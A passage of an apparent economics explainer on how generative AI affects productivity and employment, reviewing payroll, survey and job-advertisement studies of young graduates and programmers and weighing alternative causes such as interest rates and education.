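All these sources put programmers at or near the top, so the choice of score has little effect on findings about programmers, though it does affect findings about "exposed jobs" in general. If a score puts jobs in the wrong group at random, AI's effect will look smaller than it is. If the score also picks out jobs that are unusual in other ways, such as office jobs at firms hurt by high interest rates, the effect could look larger.

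### How much time does AI save?

AI's effect on productivity across the economy can be estimated by multiplying the share of workers who use it, the share of their hours in which they use it, and the share of time it saves in those hours. The FRED Blog reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used generative AI in a given week, 6.3% of all work hours were assisted by it, and 2.2% of all work hours were saved. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they use AI in about 16% of their hours, and it saves about 35% of the time in those hours.

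| | |
|---|---|
| Workers who used AI last week | 39.2% |
| × share of their hours in which they used it | 16% |
| × extra time they would have needed without it, per assisted hour | 35% |
| = working hours saved across the economy | 2.2% |

A typical user with a 40-hour week therefore uses AI for about 6.4 hours and saves about 2.2 hours. Across the economy, people do work in 100 hours that would otherwise take 102.2, so output per hour could be up to 2.2% higher than without AI.

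The gain in measured productivity is probably smaller. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that the RPS researchers used a standard model of production to convert an earlier saving of 1.6% of hours into a 1.3% rise in productivity. At the same ratio, today's saving would raise productivity by about 1.8%, or about half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT was released.

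The recent contribution is smaller still. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of hours saved rose from 1.8% to 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That increase would have added about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth, too little to stand out in the official figures.

These estimates rely on workers' guesses about how long a task would have taken them without AI. A saved hour adds nothing to output if the worker spends it chatting to colleagues. But the survey could understate AI's effect, because it misses people who use AI without noticing, for instance through writing suggestions in their email, and it measures time saved but not improvements in quality.

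Even so, 2.2% of hours is equivalent to the work of about 3.5 million people. If demand for firms' output had not grown, they could in principle have managed with that many fewer workers. But the savings are spread thinly across occupations. Adoption is above 20% in four in five occupations, though it is above 70% in only one in six, and no single task has a rate above 70%.

In some occupations the saving could be much larger. About 80% of programmers and software developers use generative AI at work. If those users relied on it for half their hours and saved as much per assisted hour as other people do, output per hour across all programmers and developers would rise by 14% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.35). Firms that wanted no more software than before would then need about 12% fewer of these workers. The 12% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share of hours in which they use AI.

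### From saved hours to fewer jobs

A typical user saves 2.2 hours a week, which is too little for a firm to cut that person's job. It takes about 18 such users to free up one full-time week, and the firm can benefit only by moving tasks between them. This is easiest when one of the 18 leaves, which is another reason to expect hiring to fall before layoffs rise.

Few workplaces have reorganised much so far. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had brought in AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In August, 26% of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

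Workers also need time to learn. Bick and colleagues find that people who had already been using generative AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, out of an average of 4.7 tasks. Some of that difference may arise because keener people started sooner. But if experience with AI in one task makes people more willing to try it in others, use will keep growing even if the models stop improving.

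The tasks that Eloundou and colleagues count as half are delayed for another reason, which is that someone has to write the extra software, connect it to the company's records and check that it works. Economists call this complementary investment, and it is why Musalem expects that productivity may dip before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to reorganise its data and procedures. Output falls by about 10%, while employment stays the same. If all 100 then do their normal work and produce 5% more, output rises to 5% above its original level.

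Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. National statistics record the lost output in the first year but mostly leave out the value of the new procedures. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found the pattern among manufacturers adopting AI. During the dip, a firm may need more staff, so AI could raise employment before lowering it.

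The J-curve is a reason not to treat today's small effects as final. But its supporters can explain away any lack of results by saying that the rise is still to come. The idea is more convincing when there is evidence that early adopters have passed the bottom of the curve.

Programmers adopted AI early, and their results so far are mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If writing code were 36% of the work on a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, each release would take 23% less time, and a team could release 30% more. With the same 36% share, AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56% unless it also sped up the other steps.

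Crane and Soto think a larger market for cheap software is more likely in the long run, but downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, so that market does not seem to exist yet.

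## What has happened to young graduates and programmers?

Recent graduates in the United States are more likely to be unemployed than the average worker. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's latest figures for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The national rate averaged about 4.1% over the same months and was 4.2% in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026* (2026).

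Recent college graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) shows that they lost this advantage in early 2019, before the pandemic and almost four years before ChatGPT. By June 2026, the gap between their unemployment rate and the average worker's was the widest on record. AI therefore did not create the graduates' disadvantage, though it may have made it worse. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, and 1.6 points of that rise came in the last three years, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The rate has since fallen to its lowest level in more than a year, even though AI use at work has probably kept growing.

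The unemployment rate does not count graduates who wanted to be junior analysts but work in shops instead. The New York Fed calls such people underemployed, meaning that their job does not usually require a degree. If AI had closed off many graduate jobs, underemployment should have risen sharply. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* puts it at 42.5% in the third quarter of 2026, the same as in the last quarter of 2025. Quartz (2026) reported a dip to 41.5% in between. *Class of 2026*, a series from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, finds that underemployment has edged up over three years but was higher as recently as 2017.

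Summer is the best time to look for a sudden change, because that is when most graduates start looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS, the monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. In earlier years, their unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu expected the class of 2026 to be the first to graduate into a labour market where AI was widely used. But unemployment did not spike that summer compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and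 Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. Because the CPS sample is small, they could have missed a modest rise.

EPI blames low hiring in general, finding that firms are hiring less in every industry, including those that employ few graduates. The information sector has lost jobs recently, but EPI calculates that the sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Even if a fifth of those graduates lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment among young graduates would rise by less than half a percentage point.

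EPI also reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown since 2023. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because EPI divides all jobs into only seven groups. One group, "professional and related" occupations, includes both nurses and programmers, so it can grow even if firms stop hiring junior programmers. Checking for this would require data on narrower occupations, with enough young workers in each.

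### The Stanford payroll study

The ADP payroll sample has both, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study of it in August 2026. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. It includes too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. Employment at its firms has also grown faster than national employment, partly because the sample leaves out firms that failed.

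The researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and divided them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. About half of the gap is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that did not happen.

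In November 2022, 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths. For every 1,000 young workers at the start, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026, if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All young workers | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

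The shortfall is 120 jobs out of 627, though some people who missed out on those jobs probably took others in the other three fifths. Total employment of young workers in the sample, which is easier to interpret, fell by 2%, while employment at all ages rose by 6%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the overall figures. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, slightly less than the average. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) list the absence of economy-wide job losses as their first finding. They also stress that they have not shown that AI caused the pattern they describe.

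Young employment growth was weaker mainly in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI, rather than declining steadily as exposure rose. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, it was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, and about 15 points lower in the next fifth. The two fifths below that did about as well as the least exposed. AI may matter only once it can do a large part of a job, or the top two fifths may differ in some other way, for instance because they contain most of the office jobs that require a degree. At ages 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was much smaller, at 5 to 7 points depending on the sample.

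### Is the gap still growing?

The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of the study reported a 13% decline, but it used a different method, so comparing that figure with 19% would exaggerate the change.

The gap does not seem to be widening faster, though one might expect it to as models improve and more people use them. It took 32 months to reach 15%, or about 0.47 points a month, and then grew by about four points in 11 months, or 0.36 a month, though rounding makes the second rate uncertain.

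A gap can also keep widening long after its cause has stopped growing, because people leave this age group when they turn 26. Imagine a firm that hires 25 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all, so that it always has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. It then cuts its intake to 20 a year and leaves it there:

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hires aged 22 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
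| Employees aged 22 to 25 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

A single cut in hiring can shrink a firm's young workforce for four years, as people hired before the cut age out of the group. Almost nobody who was aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 was still in that group in June 2026, so the real figures could reflect a fall in hiring that happened mostly in 2023. If hiring has not fallen further since then, the gap should level off around the end of 2026. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, hiring must have fallen again.

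### Fewer hires, not more departures

The Stanford researchers find the difference in hiring. Since 2022, both hiring and separations have slowed for workers of all ages, in exposed and unexposed jobs. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so firms have not been pushing them out of exposed jobs at an unusual rate. But hiring of young workers fell more in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones.

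The number of older workers would respond more slowly to the same cut in hiring. If a firm stopped hiring 45-year-olds, most of its staff in their forties would still be there a year later, whereas a firm that stopped hiring 22-year-olds would soon have none. This slower response partly explains the lack of a gap among experienced workers, which does not prove that employers value them more than before.

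### Automating and complementary uses

Anthropic's records of how people use Claude allow a closer test because they separate automating uses, in which people hand a task to Claude, from complementary ones, in which they work on it with Claude. A translator who pastes in a leaflet and sends off the result is automating, while one who asks why a sentence sounds stiff and then rewrites it herself is using AI as a complement.

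Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how employment changed with each kind of AI use, automating and complementary, while holding the other kind and total use constant. In occupations with one standard deviation more automating use (roughly how far a typical occupation lies from the average), employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The gap shrank steadily with age, to 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point at 50 and over. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers, but it was associated with growth about 2 points higher at ages 41 to 49. Usage records from late 2025 and early 2026 give similar results.

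This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would have no obvious reason to follow the way people use a chatbot. But it has weaknesses. Claude sorts the uses into automating and complementary, and the records rarely include the user's job. The occupations that score lowest for complementary use hardly appear in the records, although the results are similar without them.

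The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A new accountant may know the tax rules as well as her boss does, but not which clients tend to forget invoices. AI can also supply the tax rules. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern among young workers is hard to separate from the effect of education, because the researchers measure codified knowledge partly by how much schooling a job requires.

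Young employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their labour force, and fell least in the states that use it least. By region, it fell 21% in the West and 7% in the South. The West also has much of the technology industry, so a slump in that industry could produce part of this pattern without AI. But the national gap is almost as large when the researchers leave out technology firms, and essentially unchanged when they leave out computer occupations.

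### What the public data show

Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* most closely matches the Stanford result. It uses the QWI, the administrative records of nearly all private employers. After statistical adjustments, Tucker finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the ADP sample, and the pattern appears in most sectors.

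The hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of hires may not have, because the rate is new hires divided by existing employment. If an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 400 a year, its rate is 40%. If it later employs 850 and hires 340, the rate is still 40%, but it hires 60 fewer young people a year.

Hiring in Tucker's data fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, which is a problem for the AI explanation. Too few firms used AI at that point to explain the fall, unless many others were already holding off hiring in anticipation of AI. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends in these industries had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

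Two studies use the CPS. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article, Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into thirds by AI exposure and looked at people aged 20 to 24. The share working in the most exposed third fell about 5%, from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment in the other groups rose or held roughly steady.

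Atkinson and Yamco then followed people from month to month to find out where the change came from. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed, which counts against layoffs as the cause. Those who were unemployed found work about as often as other groups did. The change came from people entering the labour force, such as students finishing their degrees. Their chance of going straight into an exposed job has dropped by more than three percentage points since a peak in November 2023, while their chance of going into a job with low exposure held steady. Atkinson and Yamco compared this with earlier downturns and concluded that it was not a typical cyclical pattern.

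The effect on the whole economy is small. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so if everyone counted in the 0.9-point fall had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.1 percentage points. That would be roughly 140,000 people, or nearly one in a hundred of their age group.

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in the CPS in March 2026, using the company's usage-based exposure score. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an occupation with no exposure, a rate that has held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall visibly behind in 2024 and has dropped by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release is 14% lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such fall. Massenkoff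 and McCrory point out that young people who don't start these jobs may be staying where they are, taking other work or returning to education.

### Why unemployment in exposed jobs looks normal

Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. One might expect a faster rise in the most exposed occupations if young people are missing out on those jobs, but the similar increases look like a labour market that is weakening everywhere.

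The comparison has changed, however. SIEPR extended an earlier analysis from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, in EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025):

| Rise in unemployment since 2022 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| To early 2025 | 0.30 points | 0.94 points |
| To 2026 | 0.77 points | 0.85 points |

Between the two analyses, unemployment rose by almost half a percentage point in the occupations most exposed to AI and fell slightly in the least exposed. A late-starting AI effect would produce this pattern, but so would any other setback to office work. Since 2022, exposed workers have still fared no worse than the rest.

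Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had no exposure, and found that the gap in unemployment had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A quarter of American workers is about 41 million people, so AI could have put up to 400,000 of them out of work without a clear effect in the results.

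The CPS is also badly suited to identifying graduates who never found work in their field, because it classifies unemployed people by their last job. If a computer science graduate has only ever worked in a café and can't find work as a programmer, she counts as an unemployed café worker. AI could therefore raise measured unemployment in occupations whose work it doesn't affect.

EPI avoids this problem by comparing young people by education. On a scale where the average occupation scores zero, young graduates' jobs have an average AI exposure of 1.00, compared with −0.61 for the jobs of young people without a four-year degree. EPI finds that unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. If AI were behind the weak job market, it should have risen more among graduates.

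This is good evidence that something besides AI is hurting young workers, but AI could still be having a smaller effect. In most downturns, people without degrees lose more jobs than graduates do. The current slowdown might normally have raised unemployment by one percentage point for graduates and 1.5 points for people without degrees. If it rose by 1.5 points for both groups, something else would have added half a point to graduate unemployment.

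### Programmers

AI's effects should show up first among programmers. Crane and Soto use the CPS to study programmers of all ages. They include every occupation for which programming is an important skill, such as software developers, web developers and database administrators. Together, these occupations make up about 3.7% of American workers.

Before ChatGPT's release, employment in these jobs grew by about 4.9% a year, almost four times as fast as total private employment. Afterwards, growth slowed by 3.9 percentage points, to about 1% a year. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are programmers, growth fell from about 6% to roughly zero.

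Part of this could have happened because the industries that employ programmers ran into trouble. About a third of programmers work for firms that design computer systems for other companies, so when those firms lose customers, programmers lose jobs whatever AI can do. Crane and Soto therefore calculate how programmers' employment would have grown if it had kept its share of each industry:

expected growth = sum over industries of (share of programmers who work in the industry × growth of the industry's other jobs)

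Suppose 60% of programmers work for software firms and 40% for banks. Over a year, other jobs grow by 1% at the software firms and 3% at the banks. Expected growth for programmers is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, or 1.8%. If the number of programmers grows by only 0.5%, the 1.3-point shortfall must come from something specific to programmers. Crane and Soto leave programmers out when they measure each industry's growth, because a fall in programming jobs would otherwise lower the benchmark and make the shortfall look smaller.

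Programmers' employment closely tracked the level expected from employment in their industries until the pandemic, drifted from it somewhat during the pandemic, and moved further away after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto find that, after allowing for industry, growth in programming jobs has been about 3 percentage points a year slower since the release. Weakness in programmers' industries explains only about a quarter of the slowdown.

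Over three years, 3 points a year adds up to about 9% of programming jobs, or very roughly half a million. These are mostly jobs that firms never created, since the number of programmers is still growing. The estimate also depends on how long the earlier boom would have lasted. An occupation can't outgrow the industries that employ it for ever, so growth would probably have slowed eventually even without AI.

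The date of the break is uncertain too. Employment flattened in late 2022, when AI could help with short pieces of code but not much more. Crane and Soto repeated their first comparison, which did not adjust for industry, but left out 2022 and 2023. Growth was still 3.3 points slower than before, so the slowdown was not just a brief correction after technology firms overhired in the pandemic.

Other data suggest that the loss falls mainly on beginners. SIEPR's charts of the ADP sample show that employment of the youngest software developers fell while that of older developers held roughly steady or grew. Advertisements for junior developers also fell 14–15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026), which used a database of nearly all online vacancies in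 the United States. This drop was larger than in related technical occupations. However, demand for developers in general may be recovering. SIEPR cites Indeed figures showing that advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies agree on the direction. Young people are getting fewer of the most exposed jobs, mainly because firms hire fewer of them, and older workers have had no comparable losses. They disagree about the size, partly because they measure different things:

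| Study | Data | Ages | Exposed group | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP | 22–25 | Top two fifths of occupations | To June 2026 | Employment 19% short of keeping pace |
| Tucker | QWI | 22–24 | Top fifth of industry-and-state combinations | To mid-2025 | Employment down 12% |
| Atkinson and Yamco | CPS | 20–24 | Top third of occupations | To September 2025 | Share in exposed jobs down about 5% |
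| Massenkoff and McCrory | CPS | 22–25 | Top quarter by observed use | To early 2026 | New job starts down 14% |
| Crane and Soto | CPS | All | Programmers | To January 2026 | Growth about 3 points a year slower |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates. In mid-2025 the Stanford shortfall was 15%, not far from Tucker's 12%. The 19% also includes both the 11% decline in exposed jobs and the growth they missed.

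Atkinson and Yamco's result is smaller partly because they studied a broad group, a third of all jobs. Its largest occupations are shop supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives, and AI can do little of a shop supervisor's work. If young people's employment fell by 15% in a third of these jobs and stayed the same in the rest, it would fall by 5% across the group. Their younger age band also matters, because many people aged 20 or 21 are students with part-time jobs, and the main ADP results cover only full-time workers.

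The choice of exposure score also affects who is in the group. Crane and Soto compared Eloundou and colleagues' score with one based on Claude's records and found that only about half of the jobs in the top fifth on one were also in the top fifth on the other.

The most serious disagreement is between the ADP sample and the American Community Survey (ACS), a Census Bureau household survey that is much larger than the CPS but comes out only once a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same comparison on both for 2022 to 2024. The table shows employment growth for young workers in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth:

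| | ADP | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The national figure in the ACS is so close to zero that chance could explain it. In professional, information and financial services, where AI use is common, both sources show a very large gap. Nearly all the difference between them comes from schools, hospitals and government, where the ACS shows young people doing much better in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones.

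Some of that may be due to a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the weight each person in the survey gets. The Bureau advises against comparing totals from before and after the change. If every respondent counts equally, the national gap in the ACS grows from 2 points to 5, still well short of 13. Leaving out part-time workers and the self-employed, to match ADP's coverage, makes hardly any difference.

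Young people may also be moving to employers that the ADP sample doesn't cover. If a large insurer stops hiring junior accountants and a hospital outside the sample hires them instead, the sample shows a fall in young people's employment, but the national total hasn't changed. The insurer may still have changed its hiring because of AI, so the ADP figure could be right for such firms and still overstate the national fall in young people's employment.

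## Could something other than AI explain the decline among young workers?

Other things besides AI changed for office workers around the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates more steeply than it had in four decades, technology firms were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and many offices had switched permanently to remote work. Any of these could have reduced hiring in the jobs that AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll study found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% short of keeping pace, tested several of these explanations.

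### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Employers began cutting back on jobs exposed to AI months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Using a database of 238 million online job advertisements, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found in *Looking for the Ladder* that advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

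Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but their argument about dates is easy to check. In an earlier version of the Stanford study, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Few firms could have redesigned their work around AI by then, because OpenAI first let them build ChatGPT into their own software in March of that year and did not sell a version with security assurances for companies until August.

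Records of unemployment claims show a similar turning point. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) measures unemployment risk in each group of occupations by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance by the number employed. The risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. This gap began shrinking in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster. GitHub Copilot, publicly available from June 2022, can't explain the early rise, because the risk also rose for lawyers, engineers and office clerks.

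New graduates barely appear in these records, since many have not worked long enough to claim. So Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of people starting jobs in the most exposed 10% with its share of everyone starting a job. For example, if the class of 2022 made up 20% of everyone starting a job in a month but only 18% of those starting highly exposed jobs, its shortfall would be (20 − 18) ÷ 20, or 10%. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than those of 2013 to 2020, even before ChatGPT's release. They were also behind in well-paid jobs generally.

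The Stanford payroll data contain a pre-trend as well. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers grew by about 13 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points by June 2026. The first 13 points of the fall, up to November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the end of the boom explained the whole fall, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

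But the fall did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and about 0.40 points a month afterwards. If AI caused the later fall, its effect must have started just as the pandemic boom finished unwinding, and continued the decline at nearly the same pace. That is possible, but the trend has no visible break in November 2022.

### Can a general hiring freeze look like AI?

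A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can still shrink the youngest group most, because only the older groups gain workers as people age. Iscenko and Curto Millet give a hypothetical example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. After a year without hiring or layoffs, the group aged 22 to 25 is 25% smaller and every older group is the same size.

Exposed jobs are especially prone to this because many require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later. After a hiring freeze, a restaurant can still have plenty of 22-year-olds who joined at 18, but an accounting firm can't. Iscenko and Curto Millet also find that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than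 senior ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. In those groups, jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs hire people at more similar ages, so ageing should affect both alike. They conclude that firms have cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than the ageing effect can explain.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a separate note from the same team, makes the timing fit the AI explanation better. It compares young workers in AI-exposed and other jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a bank with 100 young employees in each kind of job cuts both groups to 90, this method shows no gap, since the bank's general troubles explain the cuts. If the bank cuts the exposed group to 80 and the other to 90, the method shows the difference.

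Measured this way, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and it had reached about 16% by October 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier decline. Around a third of American workers were using AI by 2024, so a decline that starts then fits AI much better than one that starts in 2022. It fits a 2022 hiring freeze less well, because in the imagined occupation above, the young group starts shrinking in the first year of the freeze.

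However, the within-firm estimates are less reliable than the simple comparison. Improving the occupation codes for the August 2026 version changed these estimates more than it changed the headline figures. The precision of the within-firm estimates also depends on which firms are included.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as advertisements for exposed jobs peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet think the rate increases are the main cause of the decline. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They argue that firms in these industries are especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing and to economic uncertainty. They also note that advertisements for exposed jobs fell more than others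 in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

Frank and colleagues find that the unemployment risk of exposed workers follows the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. They estimate that a rate of 5% is enough to explain most of the lost advantage. ChatGPT's release appears to have a large effect on exposed workers when they leave out interest rates, but once they include them, the effect is no longer significant and the release adds almost nothing to the explanation.

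This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rate has climbed steeply only once since the data start in 2015, in 2022 and 2023. Anything else that changed for office workers in those years, including the end of the pandemic boom, would also appear to follow the rate.

A more direct test is whether jobs sensitive to interest rates lost the most young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes, and found that jobs exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction work, for example, depends heavily on cheap borrowing, but AI can do little of it.

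The researchers then re-estimated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs, comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates. They did the same for education and remote work. The table shows how much lower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth for workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026. The last column, calculated from the study's standard errors, gives the range in which the true gap probably lies.

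| Compared occupations with similar | Gap, percentage points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference to the decline among young workers. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make or build things. It could miss a software start-up that depended on investors' money and lost it when rates rose. It also does not distinguish young workers from older ones.

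Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried a different measure, based on how employment in 300 industries responded to unexpected interest rate changes between 2000 and 2019. It poorly predicted which industries lost jobs after rates rose in 2022, so they could not use it to rule out interest rates as an explanation. Nobody has yet found a good measure of how the recent rate rises affected different kinds of office work.

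Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This is some evidence against rates as the cause, but the ageing effect weakens that evidence because the effect can last about four years after a single cut in hiring.

A change in tax law may also have reduced the hiring of programmers. From the 2022 tax year, American firms had to deduct the cost of research, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could therefore owe tax on most of its income, even though it made no profit. Frank and colleagues mention the change as a possible cause, but they know of no published research that measures its effect on jobs. It is unlikely to explain the wider decline among young workers, because the gap in the Stanford study is almost as large when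 technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

### Education

Of the adjustments in the table, the one for education narrows the gap most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 17.9 points to 9.1, and what remains is only weakly significant. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8.0 points and no longer significant. The likely range is then from a fall of 19 points to a gain of 3, so the data are consistent with no AI effect or with one as large as the unadjusted gap.

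How to interpret this depends on why graduate jobs did badly. Here is an invented example:

| Change in young workers' employment | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that need a degree | −12% | −6% | −6 points |
| Jobs that don't | +4% | +10% | −6 points |

Suppose that 80% of exposed jobs need a degree, but only 20% of other jobs do. Overall, employment then falls by 8.8% in exposed jobs and grows by 6.8% in other jobs, a gap of 15.6 points. Comparing only jobs with similar education requirements reduces the gap to 6 points, because it removes the part that arises from graduate jobs doing worse in general.

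If graduate jobs did worse for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, it is correct to remove that difference, and 6 points is the better estimate. But graduate jobs may have done worse because they rely on textbook knowledge, which AI can replace. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the true figure is closer to 15.6 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat their estimates with and without adjusting for education as the two ends of a range. The range is about 9 to 18 points in the sample that starts in 2018, and about 6 to 19 points in the one that starts in 2021. The data can't narrow it much because too few jobs are suitable for comparison. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation.

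In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in general, and exposure to AI made little difference. This could mean that something other than AI hurt all graduate work. But in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment of young workers rose in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed. A problem affecting only graduates can't explain that difference.

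Frank and colleagues tested whether AI had made graduates' knowledge less valuable. They used three million course syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's courses had covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more of these tasks found their first jobs faster. The effect was tiny, though, and stronger students may have chosen those courses. The syllabuses also date from 2017 or earlier.

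### Young people without degrees

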